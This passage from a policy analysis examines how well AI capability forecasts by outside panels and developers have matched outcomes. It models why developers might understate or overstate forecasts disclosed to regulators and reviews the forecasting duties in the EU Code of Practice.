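The survey also asked about capability thresholds, specifically whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during the year. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three happened. The average squared gap between these probabilities and 100% is 0.26, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. Three questions are very few, but the result fits the weakness of forecasts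 at the last step, from predicting test scores to predicting real ability. Many of the volunteers had doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help with weapons.

Extrapolating from past trends has also underestimated progress. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or two to three points every two months. In November 2026, by Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. One jump doesn't establish a new trend, but most of the other forecasting errors were also underestimates.

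### The Millennium Prize question

Mathematics comes closest to allowing a direct comparison between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, within "a year or year and a half". Later reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, solved it about two months after the end of that period.

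That August and September, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel when AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help solve one. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The 57 experts who worked in industry answered much like everyone else.

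The 10% forecast can't be scored as a bad miss, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* points out that Clay waits at least two years after publication. That made a positive result for 2027 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. The 2030 forecast could still come true because of the September proof, or it could fail because Clay takes too long. The only prize Clay has awarded came seven years after publication.

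The panel's written reasons are easier to judge than its numbers. Some sceptics relied on Clay's rules and were right. Others thought the problems needed conceptual breakthroughs beyond the current kind of AI, or repeated the view of Clay's president in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Within about a year, this second group had been proved wrong. A reader who saw only the 10% figure could not have told the two groups apart.

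A developer's disclosure can also influence an outsider's forecast. Hassabis's remark was the biggest single influence on Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom the institute interviewed. Mayland gave a 40% chance by 2030, about double the panel's median, but he had to decide whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating without a probability or published evidence to go on. Other panellists dismissed the remark as company talk or seemed not to know about it.

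Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected even slower progress. The median forecast for the site's question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was still December 2035 in June 2026. Only 17 people had answered, and a solution counts only if the AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof.

### Forecasts and outcomes

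| Who and when | Forecast | Position on 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 tournament | Olympiad gold by 2025: experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | Millennium problem solved within 12–18 months | Solved after 20 months, by OpenAI |
| 421 volunteers, for 2025 | 62% on Cybench | 82% |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | Still open |
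| Expert panel, August–September 2025 | 20% chance that AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2030 | Proof exists, Clay has not ruled |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Research intern by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | Significant ones by September 2026 |

### Calibration, and why a few results say little about it

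Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. If a developer gives ten events a 30% chance each and three of them happen, it is well calibrated at that level. If seven happen, its probabilities were probably too low.

Chance alone produces a lot of variation in how often forecast events happen. Suppose one developer correctly believes that each event has a 30% chance of happening but always discloses 10%. A second developer also discloses 10% each time, and that figure is correct for its models. After five forecasts each, there is a 36% chance that the first developer has had exactly one event and a 33% chance that the second has. A regulator that sees one event in five forecasts has therefore learned almost nothing about which kind of developer it is dealing with.

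The regulator could investigate any developer with more than a certain number of events. The table shows how often it would catch each company.

| Forecasts, all stated at 10% | Investigate at | Accurate developer investigated | Understating developer investigated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 or more events | 8% | 47% |
| 10 | 3 or more | 7% | 62% |
| 50 | 10 or more | 2% | 96% |

Fifty forecasts would do the job nicely. A developer that made four a year would need more than twelve years to supply them.

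A developer could make several forecasts about each model, but those would tend to succeed or fail together. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI results multiply to about 1 in 32,000, which would be strong evidence of poor forecasting if the results were unrelated. But the results were related, because language models improved faster than people expected and that probably raised all the scores. The four misses are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent ones would be. Nobody can calculate the calibration of developers' public forecasts at all, because those forecasts don't include probabilities.

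### Whether developers have had an advantage

No developer has published numerical answers to the questions that these panels answered, so no one has properly measured the insiders' advantage. The record suggests that it depends on how far ahead they are forecasting.

Developers clearly know more than outside forecasters about the next few weeks or months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. It asked how long the best model's METR time horizon would be by the end of the year, at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The best measured figure at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

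Anthropic's staff had been able to use that model since 24 February, so they could have told the panel that most of the year's predicted progress had already happened. This advantage comes from having a model to measure and may involve no special skill at forecasting. It has limits, as OpenAI's four-day surprise over Navier–Stokes shows.

Developers show no visible advantage over outside forecasters when predicting about a year ahead. OpenAI hit a target that it controlled but badly underestimated scientific discovery, while a crowd of volunteers came within a point of the correct score on FrontierMath. Hassabis provides the strongest evidence for an insider advantage, because he predicted the timing better than most of the outside panel. But his own project didn't produce the proof, so it is hard to say how much of his success was knowledge and how much was luck.

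Outsiders and AI company leaders disagree sharply about what will happen beyond two years, and almost none of those forecasts have resolved. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts "fall far short" of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Outsiders have tended to guess too low, which is a reason to move some way towards the leaders' forecasts, but Amodei's later date for powerful AI is a reason not to adopt them fully.

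Short-range accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between long-range forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the resolved questions did not share a particular view about long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

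The 12-month forecast in the example spans these ranges. The developer's next model is already in training, so for the first few months its staff have evidence that nobody outside the company can match. For a model that the company hasn't started training, the regulator would have much less reason to prefer the developer's forecast to one from a good outside panel.

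## Why a disclosed forecast may differ from what the developer believes

Better evidence helps the regulator only if the developer discloses what it concludes from that evidence. In the example, the obvious reason to disclose 10% instead of the staff's 30% is to avoid stricter rules. Companies also sometimes have reasons to make their next model sound more powerful than they expect it to be, and they can disclose the wrong number in good faith.

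### Reasons to understate

If the developer disclosed a forecast of 30%, it would pass the regulator's 20% trigger and probably have to start paying for safeguards now. Recent pauses suggest how much delay safeguards can involve. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and its largest run for longer. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as calling this delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose nearly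 half its lead in six weeks.

Anthropic chose the length and timing of its own delay. A regulator's rule would not give a company that choice, so the company might well want to avoid a compulsory pause even if it would have accepted a voluntary one.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that details about computing could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release. A high capability forecast could also alert competitors by suggesting that some new method is working.

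A company can understate capabilities without writing anything false. California and New York let developers set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be much more capable, although the company judged no single change large enough to report. A forecast can go out of date in the same way. The company could disclose an honest forecast of 10% in January and not update it as its staff's estimate rises to 30%.

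### Reasons to overstate

A developer may overstate its forecast because investors pay for future capability. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A company probably couldn't sell that much without far more capable models. If a developer forecasts that its next model will probably be a dangerous hacker, investors can infer that the model will also be very good at software.

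Warnings may also help with recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. An alarming forecast followed by a careful response advertises both the company's technical lead and its responsibility. A developer can therefore benefit from sounding alarmed, even if its forecast is sincere.

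A company might also hope that its warnings will lead to rules that hurt its competitors more than itself, though this is the most contested of the motives.

A regulator can't assume that these pressures cancel out, because their strength varies from company to company and probably from month to month. A stock market listing, for example, pushes the forecast one way and a planned launch pushes it the other. Investors and regulators also see the same public figure, so a company can't easily give each group the number it would like them to see.

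### The regulatory-capture dispute

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the company instead of the public. As Kahn (2026) explains in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, the accusation is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. Sacks also thinks the fear is exaggerated, and called it "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

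He repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as calling these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He has a point if everyone has to comply. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, at the annual rate of $65 billion that Kahn reports for August, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $50 million.

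Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, makes a similar complaint. He believes that Amodei means what he says, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since the government would make every company adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Sacks wants to keep regulators away from AI, while Karpf wants them to write and enforce the rules without letting the industry design them. Karpf's complaint is harder for a regulator to deal with, because a chief executive could sincerely believe forecasts that happen to suit his company.

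Kahn reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn mostly agrees with Amodei. He concedes that big restaurant chains probably comply with food safety rules more easily, but says that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

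The exemptions answer the point about fixed costs, as long as they last. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. If legislators extended the rules to these models, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

Another reply is that Anthropic has backed its warnings with sacrifices. Besides the six-week delay, it moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei writes that the company has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. A commenter on *Amodei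 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) also argues that the delay is only one of several sacrifices.

Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too expensive for a company that didn't mean what it said. Such an action gives outsiders some reason to believe the company.

However, Anthropic itself reported the delay, and outsiders can't confirm that pretraining would have begun in November. The company also gains in reputation, which offsets some of the financial cost.

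Still, these costs are decent evidence that Anthropic's warnings aren't only marketing. But a developer could avoid the same costs by disclosing a forecast low enough to avoid a compulsory pause. Higher costs therefore strengthen the case that a developer isn't overstating, but they also give a regulator more reason to worry about understating.

A developer that wanted to use regulatory capture to burden its rivals would gain most by predicting danger from the models those rivals are about to build. If it predicts danger from its own next model, it will probably face the extra duties first. A regulator should therefore be more suspicious of a developer's alarming forecast about the whole industry than of an equally alarming one about the developer's own models.

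### Whether a written record keeps developers honest

Charnock and colleagues, who studied what companies should report about models in internal use, think that developers have "only weak incentives to mislead" because reports leave a written record that regulators can go back to if a safety claim turns out to be incomplete or wrong. But they concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside the company can check.

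The argument works fairly well for facts but less well for forecasts. If a company reports that people review 90% of the changes to its training software and the true figure is 40%, a single internal document can expose the false report. But if the company discloses a 10% chance that its models will gain some capability, that forecast is compatible with either outcome. Only evidence of what the company believed at the time, such as a memo with an estimate of 30%, would show that the disclosure was insincere. A company that fears the discovery of such a memo can disclose 30%, but it can also discourage its staff from writing the number down.

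### What a regulator can learn from talk alone

Suppose there is no memo, no inspection and no penalty. A regulator can still learn something from a developer with different aims, provided the aims aren't too different. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much. Their subject is what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't verify. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides on company disclosure, solves a simple case with a manager and shareholders. With a developer and a regulator, it goes like this:

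- The developer knows t, the strictness of regulation that its next model calls for, on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator knows only that every value is equally likely.
- The developer sends a message.
- The regulator chooses a strictness y. It wants y to equal t, and its loss is (y − t)².
- The developer wants regulation that is lighter by a gap b, so its loss is (y − (t − b))².

Suppose b is 0.1. If the regulator believed whatever number it heard, a developer with t = 0.5 would report 0.4. The regulator would anticipate this and add 0.1, so the developer would report 0.3, and so on. The developer therefore can't credibly report an exact number, but it can credibly send a rough message such as "low" or "high".

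Call the dividing line c. A regulator that hears "low" knows only that t is between 0 and c, so it chooses the middle, c/2. If it hears "high", it chooses (1 + c)/2. For the line to hold, a developer exactly at c must be indifferent between the two, which means that its preferred strictness, c − 0.1, lies halfway between them:

c − 0.1 = c/2 + 0.25, so c = 0.7.

The regulator therefore chooses 0.35 after "low" and 0.85 after "high". A developer with t = 0.65 wants the regulator to choose 0.55, which is closer to 0.35 than to 0.85, so it honestly reports "low". A developer with t = 0.75 wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it honestly reports "high".

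A third message is impossible at this gap. The same reasoning about indifference shows that each group must be wider than the one above it by four times the gap, here 0.4. Three groups would need a total width of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. At a gap of 0.25, the difference in width is 1, so the lower group takes up the whole scale and the regulator learns nothing from the message. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (2020) restates the theorem to cover a gap in either direction.

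The table gives the most informative outcome for several gaps. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the strictness the regulator chooses and the one it would choose if it knew t.

| Gap b | Distinct messages | Dividing lines | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.36, 0.64, 0.84, 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
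| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

When a developer wants lighter regulation, its disclosed forecasts distinguish more finely between high levels of risk than between low ones. An admission of high risk is therefore quite informative, but the developer might give the same reassuring forecast for anything from a harmless system to a fairly dangerous one. A disclosed 10% would deserve much less weight than a disclosed 60%.

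The regulator in this model knows the gap and allows for it, so it isn't misled on average. But it learns little, which also hurts the developer. At a gap of 0.1, the developer's average loss is about four times what it would be if it could commit to telling the truth. Real regulators don't know the gap. They may also have to take the number literally under a rule like the 20% trigger in the example, in which case a disclosed 10% does mislead them.

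This analysis depends on the developer wanting stricter regulation when its model is more dangerous, even if never quite as strict as the regulator would like. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that cheap talk conveys nothing if the sender prefers the same action from the receiver whatever the truth. A company that wants no regulation, however dangerous its model, would be such a sender. The voluntary pauses suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic are not, although a company can want to be careful without wanting a regulator to require it.

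Even if the developer and the regulator have identical aims, communication between them can fail. It is always possible that the regulator ignores the developer's messages and the developer, knowing this, has no reason to make them informative.

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory in laboratory experiments. The theory correctly predicted that messages would become less informative as the two sides' interests diverged, but senders consistently revealed more than it predicted. It is unclear how far this finding applies to a company whose lawyers read every disclosure.

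Sobel also describes how a sender who can't credibly report the size of either of two quantities may still be able to report credibly which is larger. A regulator might therefore learn more by asking a developer whether dangerous hacking or help with biological weapons will arrive first than by asking for the probability of each. This works best if the developer would find the rules on hacking and the rules on biological weapons about equally burdensome. If it would find the biological rules more burdensome, it has a reason to say that hacking will arrive first.

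### When silence counts as bad news

In a cheap-talk model, a developer can say anything. The opposite assumption is that it has to prove whatever it discloses, so it can stay silent but can't lie. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that silence then doesn't hide unfavourable information, a result called unravelling.

Suppose five developers have evidence that supports chances of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of crossing a threshold, and each wants the regulator to think its chance is low. If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 30%, for each of them. The developers at 10% and 20% do better by showing their evidence. The average among the silent ones is then 40%, so the developer at 30% shows its evidence too. That raises the average to 45%, and the developer at 40% follows. Only the developer at 50% has nothing to gain by disclosing,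 and the regulator can now infer its chance from its silence.

If this worked for forecasts, a regulator would hardly need to require disclosure, but it works only under certain conditions. According to lecture notes from Duke University (2025), the company must always have the information, the audience must know that it does, and disclosure must cost nothing. The company must also be able to prove what it discloses.

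A developer can prove some of the facts behind a forecast, such as test scores, the loss curve of a training run or an order for chips. It can't prove the judgement that turns these facts into a probability of 30%, or that a document giving 10% is the forecast its managers actually use. Jiang makes a similar distinction for company accounts, saying that the assumption that managers don't lie may suit facts that others can verify, but suits managers' earnings forecasts less well, because American securities law has a "safe harbor" that protects many forecasts from lawsuits.

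A developer can also prove that its model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can show that she plays at least as well as a certain standard but not that she plays no better, since she might be playing badly on purpose. An AI developer can likewise prove to investors that a model can break into a hardened system, but it can't prove to a regulator that the model can't, because a failed test may only mean that nobody tried hard enough. Unravelling starts with the company that has the best news, and for a developer facing a capability threshold the best news is that its model is weak, which it can't prove.

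The regulator can't be sure that the developer has a forecast. It can safely assume that a frontier developer has training results and a schedule, but perhaps nobody there has estimated the chance of crossing this particular threshold. A developer with an unwelcome forecast can then pretend to have none. A developer can also avoid making a forecast. Charnock and colleagues mention this danger for internal governance, where pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely.

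Disclosure can harm a developer because competitors would like to see the evidence behind its forecast. Suppose that publishing this evidence harms each of the five developers as much as an eight-point rise in the regulator's estimate of its chance. The first three still disclose. The developer at 40% stays silent, as does the one at 50%, because disclosing would lower the regulator's estimate of its chance by only five points. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) finds a similar result for companies and stock traders. When disclosure is costly, or investors are unsure whether a manager has information, the manager discloses only news that is good enough.

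A regulator can reasonably treat it as a bad sign when a company doesn't publish test scores, particularly if it usually does, but the absence of a forecast is much harder to interpret.

### The ratchet effect

This section has so far assumed that the developer faces the regulator only once. In practice they meet every few months, and what the developer discloses this year affects next year's rules. In planned economies, a factory manager who beat the quota got a higher one the next year, so sensible managers held back. Economists call this the ratchet effect, where good performance, or candour about it, tends to bring tougher demands later.

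Suppose a developer would have to pause for four weeks if it gave an honest forecast. If it understates instead, there is a 25% chance that the regulator finds out and imposes a penalty as harmful to it as a 20-week pause. The expected loss from understating is therefore equivalent to five weeks, so the developer does better to be honest. Now suppose an honest forecast would also convince the regulator that AI is advancing faster than it had thought, and the regulator would respond with a stricter rule that sets the developer back another three weeks next year. The developer would then lose seven weeks by being honest, so it would do better to understate.

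The ratchet can therefore lead a developer to shade its forecast even when it agrees with the regulator about this year's rule, because of what the regulator would do with the information later. In the cheap-talk model, this developer would behave like one with b above zero.

The incentive to understate a forecast has limits. Once a model is on sale, everyone can see what it does, so understating may only postpone the stricter rule. A developer may even welcome a stricter rule if it also applies to its rivals. For example, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee. A White House accord then encouraged similar steps across the industry, and by November Amodei wanted them in legislation.

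A regulator could weaken the ratchet by promising not to tighten its rules for a fixed period. More generally, Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that a listener who can commit in advance to how it will respond can achieve outcomes that are impossible in cheap talk. But the promise would be hard to keep with AI. A regulator that promised in January 2026 not to tighten its rules for two years would have had to ignore Astra and the Hugging Face breach.

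### Honest errors and disagreement inside a company

A company may also sincerely believe a forecast that turns out to be wrong, as OpenAI's surprise over Navier–Stokes suggests. Optimism can push a forecast in either direction. A team that is too confident in its methods will predict capabilities too early, while one that is too confident in its safety training may underestimate what an attacker could get the model to do. Optimistic leaders can influence both kinds of forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

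A developer's staff may not agree on a single forecast. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. The companies' leaders have slowed down but not stopped. If the security team's estimate is 45% and the product team's is 10%, a company that discloses 10% reports a view that some of its staff sincerely hold.

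Choosing among internal estimates can bias a forecast without anyone lying. Suppose five teams make honest estimates that scatter around 30%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If the executives always pick the lowest, perhaps because they find its reasoning the most careful, the company will disclose about 18% on average, just below the 20% trigger. The teams would probably rely on much of the same evidence, which would make the bias smaller.

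A regulator would like to know whether a developer's forecast was wrong by mistake or on purpose, because better forecasting methods can reduce honest errors, but dishonesty calls for inspections. A series of low forecasts from a developer is weak evidence of dishonesty, unless they are lower than the forecasts of outsiders who had less information. Outside forecasters have also tended to guess too low about AI, even though they have no rules to avoid. Errors in one direction would otherwise be a stronger sign that a company was shading its forecasts, since honest errors should in principle fall on both sides of the truth.

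## What laws and codes already require developers to disclose

Most disclosure rules don't help regulators get developers' forecasts to compare with outsiders' forecasts, because the rules deal with models that already exist. The closest thing to a forecasting duty is a clause in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built.

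### The forecasting duty in the EU Code

The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says its main attraction is a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code is also obeying the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff.

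The forecasting clause is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models. Each signatory writes a safety framework with systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk the company defines itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires the company to estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The company must also justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

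The relevant date is when the company has the model, which may be months before anyone outside can use it. This suits a regulator concerned about internal use.

The permitted form of the estimate is less helpful, because a company may give just a range of dates instead of a probability distribution. Suppose the developer in the example writes that it will reach the next cyber tier in "6 to 30 months", and the regulator wants to know the chance within 12 months. If the range covers every possibility and all dates in it are equally likely, the chance is 25%. If the company meant that there was a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one, with all dates in between equally likely, the chance is 30% (10% before month six, plus a quarter of the remaining 80%). If the company thinks the early months are much more likely than the late ones, the chance could be over half. A regulator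 that starts work at 20% would start in all three cases, but if the range were "9 to 36 months", it might not know whether to start.

The company has to finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the Act's compute threshold, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It has to reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example because a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities. A developer whose staff raised their estimate from 10% to 30% in the spring should therefore probably update its framework straight away, but the company decides whether the change is big enough.

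A forecast can also have consequences under the Code. If a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, it must take measures to keep them acceptable before it proceeds. Forecasting an early date may therefore cost the company money and delay its work, which gives it the same reason to understate its forecasts as the 20% trigger does in the example.

No provision requires companies to check their old estimates against what happened. The closest rule requires each company to leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must account for factors such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that has expected capabilities later than they arrived should presumably leave a wider margin. Under the Code, the AI Office will also treat information about future developments as subject to change. This seems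 fair because plans change, but it gives a company an easy explanation for a bad forecast.

### A proposal to combine the companies' forecasts

The Code lets companies take account of aggregate forecasts that they produce with other providers. At a meeting on 27 March 2026, its signatories discussed a plan in which each company would make its own forecasts twice a year and contribute them to an anonymised aggregate. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, was involved in the plan, and the companies raised questions about the plan.

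Anonymity would remove some motives for distorting a forecast. A company could report a high number without alerting its competitors, exciting its investors or making itself the obvious target for a stricter rule. But the aggregate could hide the chance that at least one developer's model crosses a threshold, which is what a regulator most needs to know. Suppose five developers put the chance that their own next model crosses a cyber threshold within a year at 10%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 60%. The median is 10% and the mean is 21%, so the regulator in the example would wait if it received the median and start work if it received the mean. Neither figure shows that the chance of at least one model crossing is 60% or more, and would be 75% if the five outcomes were independent.

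Alternatively, every company could answer the same question about the whole industry. Combining the answers would then make more sense, and taking the median did improve accuracy in the 2022 tournament. But each company would mostly be forecasting its rivals' models, about which it has little inside information.

Anonymity also gives fairly weak protection among so few companies, because a developer that knows the mean and its own forecast can work out the average of the others. Without a record of which company made which forecast, nobody can work out how well calibrated any company is.

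Two rounds a year would be enough for slow-moving trends, but they could miss a case like Astra, which went from OpenAI's first warning to release in under four weeks.

The signatories' taskforce met again on 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the taskforce discussed copyright and how companies can learn about risks from the way people use released models, but it reports no decision on joint forecasts. The taskforce also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider advancing its capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Such a clause would make a company's timeline harder to forecast, because the timeline would depend partly on what its rivals did.

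### What the companies have published

Signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office, but they can meet their forecasting duty without publishing a forecast. CSET notes that they have to publish only summaries, only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

OpenAI seems to have taken this route. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its public summary for the EU and the framework that California requires. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but doesn't estimate when a model will reach any of them. It has no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The unredacted version may contain dates for all of these.

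The tiers would make some forecasts hard to score. A model in OpenAI's second cyber tier might automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and honest assessors could disagree about which targets those are. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. A forecast would therefore have to specify whether it predicts when a model will have the capability or when OpenAI will start treating a model as if it did. With Astra, those two dates could have been more than three weeks apart.

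Astra also raises a problem with the top of the scale. The third cyber tier is worded almost exactly like OpenAI's Critical threshold, so a model that meets one should meet the other, and the published framework has no fourth tier. If a model met both, OpenAI would have nothing left to forecast for cyberattacks until it defined another tier, as the Code requires. It would write the definition and the forecast at about the same time, and could choose a tier it didn't expect to reach soon.

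Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) attaches no dates to its capability thresholds either, but it relies on a kind of short-range forecast. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its Critical Capability Levels to warn it when a model may reach a level before the next full assessment. To set these thresholds, Google has to estimate how fast its models are improving. As a hypothetical example, if the next assessment is three months away and scores are rising by five points a month, the alert threshold should be at least 15 points below the critical level. Google may adjust these thresholds when the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is too small. The AI Office would probably learn a good deal from Google's assumed rates of progress.

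Google aims to share information with governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The information may include the model's characteristics, its test results and Google's plans for reducing the risk. Because this commitment applies only after a model has reached the critical level, it gives regulators no advance warning that the model will reach it.

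xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists "forecasting of general trends" among the ways the company gathers information for risk analysis. The phrase comes from another part of the EU Code, which gives algorithmic efficiency, computing use, data and energy as examples. A company can forecast all four without estimating when its own model will be able to help someone attack a power station.

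Developers could disclose more useful forecasts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, has a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. One of its sample tiers applies when a model succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose a developer's best model can manage two-hour challenges, and the length its models can manage has been doubling every five months. Two more doublings, or about ten months, would bring that length to eight hours. The developer could publish that as its central estimate, with probabilities for earlier and later dates, and anyone could check it afterwards.

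Outsiders already make such forecasts. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives a 78% chance that Anthropic will determine by May 2027 that it has reached a higher safety level. It notes that Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model at hacking, is still in the lower cyber tier of Anthropic's framework because it lacks autonomous, novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic's staff could answer the same question using training results that FutureSearch has never seen.

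### Plans and research findings in model reports

Signatories also give the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. Most of the report consists of measurements, including all test results relevant to understanding the model's risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

Two of its other requirements concern future models. One, Measure 7.3(4), requires the company to outline how it plans to improve the model over the next six months and what part other AI systems will play in that work. The company must also describe, in general terms, how later models may differ in what they can do and how they tend to behave, and any new safeguards it intends to add. This would help a regulator work out whether a forecast changed because of a research finding or a postponed training run. But six months is only half the period of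 the forecast in the example. It is also the regulator's whole lead time, so a regulator that learned of a plan a month late would be a month late with its safeguards.

Measure 7.5 covers findings that could materially change the risks. Its examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving models, and new designs that materially advance efficiency or capability. The AI Office could use such findings to make its own forecast instead of relying on the company's. The measure arguably covers a finding like the sharp bend in OpenAI's loss curve since February 2026, particularly if the company knows which research caused it.

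A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the findings but can omit the six-month plans, so those plans could arrive three weeks after release. The company then updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable one is due for release within a month.

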